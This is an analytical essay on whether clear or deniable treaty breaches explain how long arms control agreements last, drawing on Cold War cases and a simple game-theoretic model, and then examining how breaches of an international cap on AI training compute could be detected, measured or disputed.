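The evidence from the design and the debris therefore supports the American conclusion, but it does not confirm Washington's account of how it reached that conclusion. It does not show that Russia flew the 9M729 from a fixed launcher before 2015, or that the general's statement about the tests was false. It also does not show whether Russia's leaders set out to evade the treaty, as Coats believed, or were taking a risk to win concessions on missile defence, as Mizin suspected. Flight records from Kapustin Yar could settle what happened in the tests, but neither government has published them.

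## Does the clarity of violations explain how long treaties last?

The INF Treaty ended after years of argument about a breach that outsiders could not check. The 1963 test ban, which a government could hardly break in secret, is still in force. Cases like these suggest an argument about why some treaties last:

1. When a breach is clear, the other parties respond to it.
2. A government that expects a response is less likely to cheat.
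3. When a breach is deniable, the cheater escapes a response and the other parties lose trust in the treaty.
4. So agreements whose breaches would be clear last longer than agreements whose breaches would be deniable.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that treaties end mainly because of cheating or suspected cheating. Some end for other reasons. New START ended because it reached its expiry date. In 2002, the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which it had signed with the Soviet Union in 1972, because it wanted missile defences that the treaty forbade.

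### A model with false alarms

A simple model, based on an idea from economics, shows how much clarity could matter in principle. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members can see the market price but not how much the others sell. A low price may mean that a member has cheated by selling too much, or only that customers are buying less. The members respond to a low price with a price war in either case, because cheating would be profitable if they didn't. Price wars therefore break out in the model even when every member keeps to the agreement.

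The same reasoning applies to two states under an arms treaty. The payoffs here are invented for illustration. In each period, each state gets 3 if both comply, and a state that cheats alone gets 5. Neither can see what the other does, but an alarm goes off with probability p if a state cheats, and a false alarm goes off with probability q if both comply. After an alarm, the treaty ends, both states arm, and each gets 1 per period forever. Each state values the next period at δ times the present one, where δ is between 0 and 1.

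While the treaty lasts, each state is better off by 2 per period than it would be in an arms race. If W is the total value of this advantage, counting future periods at their reduced weight, then:

W = 2 + δ(1 − q)W, so W = 2 / (1 − δ(1 − q))

A state that cheats for one period gains 2 immediately, because it gets 5 instead of 3, but it raises the chance of losing W in the next period from q to p. Compliance is at least as good as cheating when:

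δ(p − q)W ≥ 2, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 / (1 + p − 2q)

| Chance that cheating raises an alarm (p) | Chance of a false alarm (q) | Weight needed for compliance | Average life if both comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | unlimited |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.71 | 10 periods |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 10 periods |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.68 | 100 periods |

When detection is perfect, even fairly impatient states comply. When cheating raises an alarm only three times in ten, states comply only if they care about the next period almost as much as the present one. If cheating is no more than twice as likely as compliance to raise an alarm, any state that values the next period less than the present one will cheat, so the treaty cannot work.

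Once the states are patient enough to comply, the treaty's average life depends only on the false-alarm rate, q. Better detection doesn't make the treaty last longer, because nobody is cheating and only a false alarm can end it. If q is 0.1 per period, a treaty that every state obeys still ends after ten periods on average.

The accuser in the bottom row of the table insists on stronger proof than the one in the second row. This accuser misses half of all cheating instead of 40 per cent, yet compliance is slightly easier to sustain and the treaty lasts ten times as long. Clear violations are valuable in the model mainly because they let a government demand strong proof and still catch most cheaters.

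The temptation to cheat matters about as much as detection. If cheating alone were worth 4 instead of 5, the weight needed for the treaty in the third row would fall from 0.91 to 0.77. Doubling the chance of detection instead would lower it from 0.91 to 0.71.

Governments rarely abandon a treaty permanently at the first alarm, so the model overstates the damage from one false alarm. In Green and Porter's model, firms resume cooperating after a price war. A shorter punishment does less harm when the alarm is false, but it also deters violations less.

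*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) also treats arms control as a repeated game. Its model allows for violations that the monitor misses but not for false alarms, so the monitor never accuses a state that complied. One of the paper's own cases, Iraq, fits this assumption badly. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and to admit inspectors. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. But it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that both concealed the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam.

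Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam feared inspections would help the United States overthrow him. He had some reason to, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction of inspections as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003. The false alarm came mostly from what officials inferred when Iraq refused access, not from a malfunctioning instrument.

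### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty is a good test of the claim that clear breaches bring a response. It allowed each side to defend only two sites against long-range missiles, and later only one. A large radar can warn of incoming missiles, but one deep inside a country might also track them overhead and guide interceptors towards them. The treaty therefore required early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outwards. In the early 1980s the United States found the Soviet Union building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia.

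*Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) describes the dispute that followed. The radar was too large to hide, so the two governments agreed that it existed and who was building it, but they disagreed about whether it was legal. Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed, and proposed a definition of the country's edge that would have included Krasnoyarsk.

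The United States raised the matter in the treaty's consultative commission in 1983 and reported the breach in 1984. In 1987 three members of Congress visited the site. They concluded that the radar's location and direction broke the treaty, and doubted it would be much use for tracking objects in space. But they largely agreed that it could not manage a missile defence either, so the breach had little military value. Soviet officials eventually had to concede in the commission that the radar was poorly suited to its claimed purpose. In September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle it.

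Podvig and Woolf think the nature of the breach helped, because the United States could present its case clearly and in public. But most of that case was available in 1983, and Moscow held out for six more years. By 1989 Gorbachev wanted a treaty to reduce long-range weapons, which became START I, and American officials had reportedly told Moscow that the Senate would be hard to persuade while the radar stood. The United States never left the ABM Treaty over the radar. It insisted that the radar be fully dismantled and made that a condition of a later agreement that Moscow wanted.

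The United States also had mixed motives. The accusation became public shortly after Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a national missile defence that the ABM Treaty did not permit. A Soviet breach of the treaty made the plan easier to justify.

The case is evidence against the idea that states are less likely to break a treaty when the violation would be clear. Soviet planners must have known that American satellites would find the radar, and according to Podvig and Woolf, the planners chose the site for convenience.

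### Visible breaches that went unpunished

Governments have let other visible breaches pass. The 1963 test ban allows underground nuclear tests only if they don't spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. In January 1965 the Soviet Union blew a crater in the Kazakh steppe with a buried nuclear charge, and American monitors detected debris outside Soviet territory. The Soviet government replied that the explosion had been underground and the leak insignificant. The United States asked questions and then let the matter drop.

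The United States had leaks of its own. In December 1970, its Baneberry test released a radioactive cloud through a crack in the Nevada desert. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration formally accused Moscow of breaking the Limited Test Ban Treaty's rule against spreading radioactive debris across borders, but neither country left the treaty. The debris was easy to detect, and wind patterns pointed to its source. Both governments tolerated the leaks because neither side gained militarily from them and because a strict reading of the rule would have threatened their own testing.

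Russia's RS-24 missile was a more deliberate case. START I barred the parties from adding warheads to an existing type of missile, and it required new types to differ substantially from old ones so that no party could evade the rule by renaming a missile. In 2007 Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M missile with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. Podvig and Woolf consider this something that would normally be a violation, and arguably a militarily significant one, because it let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads it could not have deployed otherwise. The United States decided not to pursue it. Instead, the two sides agreed that Russia would mark the launcher with paint and attach a red box to the front of the missile's canister so that inspectors could tell the RS-24 from the nearly identical Topol-M.

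The American moratorium on nuclear testing is another example, although it is a national policy and not a treaty. SWP notes that it contains a clause allowing the United States to resume testing if another state tested. India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested since 1996, but the United States did not resume. When Donald Trump announced in October 2025 that it would, he pointed to alleged Russian and Chinese tests, which are much harder to prove. His energy secretary soon played down the announcement.

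Fred Iklé, a strategist who later headed the American arms control agency, had expected this kind of trouble. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection deters a government only if it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) summarizes his better-known article on what should happen after a violation is detected. Iklé doubted that world opinion would do much, because people forget quickly, and he expected the injured country to hesitate over sanctions that might harm more important policies.

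Iklé divided military responses to violations into restorative and punitive ones. A restorative response brings back the military situation that would have existed without the treaty. Iklé thought this deterred poorly, because a country that cheats gains if it isn't caught and is no worse off than before if it is. A punitive response uses new military spending to leave the cheater worse off than if it had never signed, but it also costs the injured country money and risks an arms race.

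Iklé's objection to restorative responses is too sweeping. In the model above, losing the treaty is the only punishment, and it deters because both states prefer the treaty to an arms race. Restoration fails to deter a government that does not value the treaty, or that expects a short secret lead to be decisive.

Roberts observes that treaties with many members face an additional problem, because a breach may threaten only a few of them. Middle Eastern countries took little interest in North Korea's violations of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and East Asian countries took little interest in Iraq's. He also suspects that some governments dispute American evidence because disputing it is more convenient than acting on it. Clear evidence would at least deprive them of this excuse.

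The best evidence that governments fear exposure is the effort they put into hiding violations. If the American account of the 9M729 tests is right, Russia arranged two series of flights so that each would look legal. A government that expected no consequences would have had little reason to do this. Successful deterrence is harder to observe, because a government that considers cheating and decides against it seldom leaves a record.

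### Secret breaches and the treaties that outlived them

A treaty can survive a deniable breach. The Biological Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it, but soon after signing in 1972 began greatly expanding its secret germ-weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise.

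Deception was relatively easy because the convention had no inspectors and the equipment for making germ weapons also has innocent uses. Daley notes that a fermenter can produce beer or vaccines. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States suspected a germ-weapons accident. Moscow blamed contaminated meat and kept to this story for over a decade, until a senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

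Russia, Britain and the United States then began a trilateral process meant to bring Russia into full compliance. The process never gave the Western countries access to Russia's main military laboratories. The convention still has no standing verification system, but it remains in force.

The Biological Weapons Convention survived partly because the other large parties had little wish to copy the Soviet programme. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, and thought this wise whether or not the Soviet Union complied. Most members had little temptation to cheat, even though they were unlikely to be caught.

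Despite its long life, the convention failed for almost two decades to restrain one of the states it mattered most to restrain. How long a treaty lasts is therefore a poor measure of how much it achieves, and anyone who judges treaties by it will overrate those that nobody can enforce.

By contrast, Russia could deny throughout that its 9M729 missile breached the INF Treaty, but the United States still responded by withdrawing. That response was out of proportion to the military stakes as James Mattis, Trump's first secretary of defense, had described them. According to the Congressional Research Service, he told senators in early 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage".

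Deniable breaches seem to erode trust. In *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, Egel and Vaynman (2021) argue that people exaggerate the damage, since Soviet cheating did not prevent the INF Treaty or START I. They are right that it did not bring down the ABM Treaty either, but their same claim about SALT II, an unratified 1979 agreement to limit long-range weapons, is overstated. The United States accused Moscow of developing a forbidden missile and of encrypting test data that it should have left readable, and Moscow disputed both charges. In 1986 Reagan cited Soviet violations when he announced that the United States would no longer keep to the agreement's limits.

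Accusers can lose trust as well. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration said that the Soviet Union and its allies were using chemical and biological weapons, known as "yellow rain", in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Roberts writes that the charge failed to win support, and that many friendly governments concluded they could not rely on the United States to get its evidence right. An unproven charge can therefore make the next one harder to prove, even if it is true.

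### Disputed facts and disputed rules

Some scholars think that some ambiguity helps treaties. In *On Compliance*, the lawyers Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that governments seldom set out to break their agreements, and that apparent violations more often come from unclear wording, a lack of capacity to comply, or the time large changes take. They treat unclear wording as a legal defence, so no violation has occurred if the other parties accept it. They also think parties should ask whether overall compliance is acceptable rather than insist on perfection.

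On this view, ambiguity can give the parties time to fix a problem, because a government can change its conduct without confessing. The red box on the RS-24 worked roughly this way, although it made the missile acceptable without removing any warheads. The Obama administration was less flexible about the 9M729. According to Podvig and Woolf, it was apparently willing to discuss a return to compliance only if Russia first admitted the breach, even as an inadvertent one. Russia's leaders refused. An offer that required no admission might also have failed, because Russia had long had reservations about the INF Treaty, but the administration would have lost little by making it.

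States can also use the time allowed for repair to cheat. Moscow used its denials about Sverdlovsk to protect a programme that kept growing, and Russia reportedly deployed the 9M729 while Moscow and Washington were arguing about whether it was legal. Chayes and Chayes provide little evidence that deliberate cheating is rare, and they admit that nobody can measure how often states comply in general.

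They also defend general wording, arguing that detailed rules lead to loopholes and that the North Atlantic Treaty has lasted despite its very general language. An alliance is a weak guide to arms control, because its members want one another to be strong. The 1963 test ban is a better example. It is only two or three pages long and has outlived START I, which was as long as a telephone directory.

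Canfil (2026) argues in *Convergent Flexibility* that efforts to remove legal ambiguity can make it harder to apply the law to inventions its drafters did not foresee. But broad wording can also cause disputes. The INF Treaty's short, general definition of a cruise missile arguably covered armed drones, which gave Russia grounds to accuse the United States of violating it.

These writers defend flexible rules, which are compatible with clear facts. In the ABM Treaty dispute, both sides agreed that the radar existed but disagreed about what counted as the edge of a country and what the radar was for. The INF Treaty set a precise threshold of 500 kilometres, but the two governments could not agree on which missile had flown or how far.

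Agreement on the facts seems to help treaties last more than precise rules do. Where the parties agreed on what had happened, they settled the radar dispute, compromised on the RS-24 and came to tolerate radioactive leaks. The argument about the 150-kiloton test limit eased after they measured explosions together and had shared data. They never agreed on the facts about the 9M729.

New START is an exception. Russia openly refused inspections and then suspended its participation. The facts were not in doubt, but Russia and the United States still failed to restore the inspections. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* describes Russia as suspending the treaty's transparency process, and Russia said it would keep observing the numerical ceilings. Agreement about the facts gave diplomats something definite to negotiate over, but both governments also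 had to want a settlement.

### The cases side by side

| Agreement and breach | How clear was the breach? | What the other side did | Life of the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 test ban: debris from underground tests crossed borders | Clear facts, dispute over whether small leaks counted | Complained but stayed in | 63 years so far |
| ABM Treaty: Krasnoyarsk radar | Clear location, disputed purpose, admitted in 1989 | Demanded dismantlement and stayed in | 30 years, until the United States withdrew |
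| Biological Weapons Convention: Soviet programme | Deniable until defections and the admission of 1992 | Made accusations, later held talks | 51 years so far |
| INF Treaty: 9M729 missile | Deniable while the treaty was in force | Withdrew | 31 years |
| START I: RS-24 missile | Clear facts | Agreed on a red box | 15 years, its full term |
| New START: refused inspections | Clear facts, disputed excuse | Found a breach and withheld its own data | 15 years, its full term after an extension |

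START I and New START had expiry dates, so their lifespans are weak evidence about the effect of breaches. Of the other four treaties, the longest-lasting had a clear breach, the next two had deniable ones, and the shortest-lived had a clear one. This does not look like the pattern the argument predicts. The 150-kiloton limit, whose alleged breaches were deniable for more than a decade, is also still in force.

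Four cases are too few to prove the argument, even if they fitted it. If two of four treaties had clear breaches and clarity had no effect, those two would still be the two that lasted longest one time in six, because there are six ways to choose two treaties out of four. Labelling a treaty by a single breach is also crude. The INF Treaty survived the discovery of the undeclared SS-23 missiles, and New START had both a long dispute over converted launchers and an open refusal of inspections.

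Other causes also affected how long these agreements lasted, including substitutes for nuclear testing such as computer simulation, public opinion, the American desire for missile defences, and the growing arsenals of countries outside the treaties, especially China's.

Good relations can also produce clarity, so it is hard to tell which is the cause. Gorbachev gave way over the radar when he wanted a new treaty, and the joint measurements of 1988 took place while relations were improving. Yeltsin acknowledged the germ-weapons programme after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Podvig and Woolf think that better relations between Washington and Moscow led to the INF Treaty and START I, rather than the reverse. If they are right, clear findings and lasting treaties might occur together because both depend on governments that want to cooperate.

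### Which agreements get signed

Comparisons among signed treaties also leave out the agreements governments never made. If a state can monitor its rival from outside, using satellites or spies, the rival does not have to admit inspectors who might expose its military weaknesses. Coe and Vaynman find that most Cold War agreements covered weapons each side could monitor by itself.

The negotiations between the two world wars followed the same pattern. The great powers agreed in 1922 to limit large warships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies and newspapers could count them. They reached no agreement on aircraft or armies. Factories could switch from civilian to military planes, and trained conscripts could return to civilian life but still be called up for war. Inspectors might have tracked both aircraft and troops, as they had in defeated Germany, but Britain refused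 to admit them, partly because they would have discovered how low its military stocks had fallen.

Better monitoring made one Cold War agreement possible. Coe and Vaynman compare the failed 1964 talks on freezing the number of long-range weapons with SALT I, which had similar aims and succeeded in 1972. Between the two, satellites became good enough to count missile silos. The INF Treaty needed inspections because it covered mobile missiles, which satellites could lose track of. The negotiators reached agreement only after dropping the idea of inspections at any time and place, which American officials decided they could not accept at their own facilities either.

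Governments may refuse to sign agreements whose breaches would be very hard to detect, leaving mostly fairly verifiable treaties to compare. This selection makes it hard to see how clarity affects how long treaties last. Similarly, height matters a great deal for becoming a professional basketball player, but it predicts little about which professionals have the longest careers, because almost all of them are tall. The main exception among treaties is the Biological Weapons Convention. Governments could accept its weak verification because many of them did not think biological weapons were worth having.

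The warship limits were also short-lived, even though they were easy to monitor. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the 1922 treaty, and the limits lapsed two years later. Secret cheating is less attractive when violations are clear, but a government that no longer wants a treaty can leave openly, as the United States did with the ABM Treaty. Clarity probably affects whether governments accept a limit more than how long they keep it.

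## Would a breach of a training-run cap be clear or deniable?

A large training run happens in particular buildings over particular weeks, and hundreds of people may know about it. In those respects it resembles a nuclear test. But a cap would allow most runs and forbid only those above a certain size, so an accuser would have to show how many operations a run performed. No sensor outside the data centre can count them.

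### What a large run leaves behind

A large training run uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. It leaves plenty of evidence, but the accused state or companies under its control hold most of it.

| Trace | Who holds the evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in use | The owner, or the cloud company that rents them out and bills for them | What the chips computed |
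| Electricity | The operator and its power supplier; satellites may detect the heat | Whether the work was AI training or, say, climate simulation |
| Network traffic | The operator | What the data contained, if encrypted |
| Staff | The employees themselves | Whether anyone will talk |
| Code, data and saved copies of the model | The developer | Whether the records are genuine and complete |
| The finished model | Everyone, if the developer publishes it | How much data the developer trained it on |

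*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty monitoring and enforcement tools by how ready they are. Cloud billing records and rough power monitoring are usable now. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 20,000 of them can draw 14 megawatts, not counting cooling, which any electricity company would notice. But no published study has measured how often power monitoring wrongly flags other heavy computing as AI training. Classifiers that also use data on network and chip activity have recognised training with 95 per cent accuracy on cooperative cloud systems, but nobody has tested them systematically against an operator who disguises the work. Even a perfect classifier would show only that training took place, and a cap permits training below its limit.

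Staff may be the best source of evidence of a breach, since any of them might report it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) counts 287 people credited in the developer's own paper for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. But a government could give a secret run to a small, vetted team, and the team can shrink further as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

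### Estimating the total from outside

Suppose an accuser establishes that a rival used 20,000 H100-class chips for 90 days. Each can do about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers often use for training. At full speed, the chips would perform:

20,000 × 10^15 × 7.776 million seconds = 1.56 × 10^26 FLOP

Chips in a training run never reach full speed, because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. The share of full speed they achieve is called utilisation. At 30 per cent utilisation the run's total is 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, at 40 per cent it is 6.2 × 10^25, and at 50 per cent it is 7.8 × 10^25. If the cap is 6 × 10^25, the run exceeded it only if utilisation was above about 39 per cent. If the accused says utilisation was 35 per cent, outsiders cannot rule that out.

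The accuser is also unlikely to know the exact number of chips and days. If each figure could be wrong by 10 per cent in either direction, the range widens to 3.8–9.4 × 10^25.

Seismologists had a similar problem with the 150-kiloton limit, and they reduced it by directly measuring an explosion at the Soviet test site. Such calibration would help less with a training-run cap. The rock under a test site stays the same between explosions, but developers keep changing the models, software and networks that affect utilisation. Baker and colleagues put its full range at below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the type of work, the hardware and the software.

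Even two honest parties could count the same run differently. An H100 can do about twice as many operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so a cap has to say whether a less precise operation counts the same. Developers also save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. A common version of this technique adds about a third to the number of operations. A run that needs 5 × 10^25 operations without recalculation then takes 6.7 × 10^25, and it would exceed a cap set between those figures only if the treaty counts the recalculations.

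The developer itself can know the total quite precisely. For a standard language model, a good approximation is:

training FLOP = 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words that it trains on. Unlike a bomb designer, a developer can choose a run's total compute in advance, so it would have a weaker excuse for exceeding the limit. It could also aim to finish just below the limit.

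### What counts as one run

Developers rarely produce a modern model in a single uninterrupted computation. They first train it to predict huge amounts of text (pre-training). They then often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Producing the attempts takes a lot of computation, but it is inference, the ordinary use of a model to generate output. Developers may also have an older model write synthetic data for the new one to learn from.

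Take an invented developer that does all of this under a cap of 6 × 10^25 FLOP:

| Stage | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4.5 × 10^25 | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| Updating the model in reinforcement learning | 0.6 × 10^25 | 5.1 × 10^25 |
| Generating the attempts for reinforcement learning | 1.2 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^25 |
| Generating synthetic data with an older model | 0.9 × 10^25 | 7.2 × 10^25 |

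The developer complied if only updates to the new model count toward the cap, but broke it if the attempts count too. The parties could disagree about this even with complete and accurate records, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that the Krasnoyarsk radar existed but disagreed about its purpose.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) focuses on pre-training and says that rules may later have to cover inference or the stages after pre-training. That focus was reasonable when pre-training used most of the computation. A cap on pre-training constrains developers less as they use more computation in other stages.

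A treaty could define the total broadly. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act, which sets extra duties for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) in the cumulative total. This settles the question about the developer in the table but leaves others open. If an older model wrote data for five new ones, the parties need a rule for dividing the compute it used among the five. The parties also have to decide whether the count starts again when a developer pauses for six months and then trains the same model further, and whether to include failed attempts and small experiments, which improve the final model indirectly.

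Work spread over several sites raises a similar question. If four data centres each perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP towards one model, the total exceeds the cap even though each site stays far below it. The operators could say that the projects were separate, and disproving this would require records of what passed between the sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that clusters of around 5,000 chips might jointly carry out a large run, so inspectors may need to monitor even fairly small facilities.

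### The argument over DeepSeek

The argument that followed the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its V3 model in December 2024 resembles a dispute over a training cap, though no treaty limited training at the time. DeepSeek's technical report said that V3 was trained on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, in 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that came to about $5.6 million. The report stated that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many news reports treated it as the model's total cost.

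Outsiders can check whether DeepSeek's figures are consistent. DeepSeek published the model, which uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Dividing by the reported chip-time gives 3.3 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, about a third of the chip's 16-bit speed and a sixth of its 8-bit speed. Both fractions are plausible, so the figures are consistent.

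DeepSeek's reported figures could be consistent with each other and still be false. Anyone can count the parameters in the published model, but not the tokens it was trained on. If DeepSeek had trained on twice as much text for twice as many chip-hours and reported half of each, the calculated utilisation would have been the same.

The accusations that followed were mostly about how many chips DeepSeek had. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, told CNBC he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which American rules barred from sale to China. The research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated a total of about 50,000, but it included related chips that Nvidia had been allowed to sell in China. That June, Reuters quoted a senior American official saying that DeepSeek had obtained large volumes of H100s. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully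 acquired H800s.

In September 2025 DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that turning V3's base model into R1, a reasoning model, had cost $294,000 and used 512 H800s. In the supplementary material, it acknowledged that it also owned A100s, an older restricted chip, and had used them in preparatory work. In December The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwell chips, a newer Nvidia generation. Nvidia said it had seen nothing to substantiate the smuggling scheme described.

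DeepSeek's admission about the A100s settled one small point. The central claims did not contradict each other, because a company with 50,000 chips can use 2,048 of them for one run. None of the accusers published purchase records for the H100s, and DeepSeek did not publish logs that would let outsiders confirm the total for V3. Outsiders therefore could not rule out either side's explanation.

How much this uncertainty matters would depend on where a cap was set. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts R1's total training compute at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. R1 would therefore have breached a cap of 10^24 FLOP on DeepSeek's own figures. V3 would have exceeded 10^25 FLOP only if DeepSeek had trained it on about three times as much text as it reported.

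### Checking from inside the data centre

Under a treaty, inspectors could ask for evidence that DeepSeek's critics never had. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: confirm that declared computations happened as described, check that they comply with the rules, account for all other use of known clusters, and make sure that there are no hidden clusters. A cheat needs to defeat only one of these.

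Inspectors could confirm a declared run using the copies of a model that developers save during training. They would pick two consecutive copies at random, repeat the computation between them on chips that both sides trusted, and check whether the result closely matched the second copy. A developer might invent a convincing history, so researchers have proposed further checks. The developer would have to start from verifiably random numbers and use its data in a verifiably random order, and inspectors would test whether each copy had memorised the data it was just trained on. Researchers have run only limited experiments on these defences. Some reinforcement learning is especially hard to check because the model produces its own data during training, so nobody can fix the order beforehand.

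If a model's training history is genuine from the first saved copy to the last, inspectors can calculate the total compute used to train it. But they would still not know what else the same chips had done. To find out, they could use compute accounting, which compares the work a cluster could have performed with the work its owner has declared.

The 20,000 chips in the earlier example provide 43.2 million chip-hours in 90 days. Suppose the owner declares one run of 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the cap, and inspectors confirm it. At 35 per cent utilisation, the run would use almost all the chip-hours. At 50 per cent, it would use only 30 million, leaving 13 million, enough for another 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If the owner secretly used those chip-hours to train the same model further, the true total would be 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

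Inspectors therefore have to decide what utilisation to assume. If they assume 35 per cent, a more efficient cheat can hide a large amount of computing. If they assume 50 per cent, an honest owner with mediocre engineers appears to be missing 13 million chip-hours, which causes a false alarm. Baker and colleagues suggest modelling the work more closely, comparing its detailed power use with the expected pattern, or helping the owner become more efficient, but they expect significant margins of error to remain.

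Chips that recorded their own operations would avoid this guesswork. H100s already contain counters, but engineers designed them to find faults. Ansari thinks they offer the weakest protection against a determined cheat because software can access them. Purpose-built meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely enough. They would also have to resist tampering by a government with physical control of the chips. The record so far is discouraging, with Intel reporting 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for protecting computations.

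Monitoring devices outside the chips would be easier to secure and could be added to existing data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), presents the most recent design, which puts a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device calculates a hash of the data passing through, a short code that would almost certainly change if the data were altered but does not reveal its contents. Inspectors receive only the hashes, while the owner keeps the data. Inspectors can later pick a hash and require the owner to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would repeat the computation.

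Checking records at random keeps the work manageable, as it did for New START's missile inspections. If the owner has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random tests have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however much data the cluster handles. This assumes that repeating a computation reliably shows whether a record is false, which is still a research problem.

The device exists only as a design, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. It is meant to prevent anyone from sending results out of the data centre through the cables unnoticed, but it would not stop a secret run inside. It would also depend on guards or cameras to stop people from carrying the results out by hand.

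These tools are promising but unfinished. Even Harack and colleagues, who are hopeful about the next few years, judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today. Interviews and whistleblower protections could start much sooner because they need no new hardware.

Even with all this access, inspectors might produce little public proof. To protect trade and military secrets, their tests could be designed to report only whether a run passed or failed. Other governments would have to trust the test, because they could not examine the code or data behind it. A country accused because of a failed test could blame faulty equipment, and the inspectors might be unable to publish enough evidence to rebut that claim.

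### A much lower cap, and better algorithms

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want to halt progress towards superintelligence, have drafted an agreement to limit training. Its main limit is a ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is far below the largest current runs. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. At 40 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only 18 days to pass 10^22.

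A limit as low as 10^24 FLOP would end most arguments about utilisation, because 20,000 chips training one model for 90 days could stay below it only by running at less than 0.7 per cent of full speed. An accused government would do better to claim that the chips were answering users' questions with an existing model, not training a new one. The dispute would then be about what the chips were doing, as it is about whether a small tremor under a nuclear test site was a nuclear test.

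The physical layout of a cluster could help to settle whether its chips had been used for a training run above the cap. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow links could carry text to users but not the much larger volumes of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. An isolated group of 128 H100s would need more than seven months to reach 10^24 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation.

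The drawback of such a low limit is that it forbids repeating runs that companies have already completed. Besides R1, it would rule out OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

A fixed cap also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by two-thirds each year. If that continued for three years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match the ability that had previously required 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Everyone could then obey the cap, and prove it, while building the models it was meant to prevent. This flaw in the rule would remain even if every breach were undeniable.

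However, better algorithms make breaches easier to deny. When a developer releases a model that seems too good for its declared computation, rivals may suspect a secret run, and the developer can credit a new method. DeepSeek's critics heard this explanation. Even if the method is real, it may be a trade secret that an honest developer might have to reveal to clear its name. To slow progress in algorithms, the draft would also ban some AI research, but research is harder to monitor than a large cluster because it needs only people and modest equipment.

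### Which breaches would be clear

A run far above the cap on a monitored cluster would probably be clear once the inspection tools worked. Suppose a developer used 60,000 H100s for 90 days under a cap of 6 × 10^25 FLOP. It would have stayed under the cap only if it had used less than 13 per cent of the chips' capacity, and a company would have little reason to waste expensive chips like that. To hide the run, the developer would have to explain months of chip time, keep a large staff quiet and produce false records that survived random checks. It might still argue that the work was several separate runs, so the treaty would need a firm definition of a single run. Without inspections, the developer could still deny the run even if rivals were privately sure of it.

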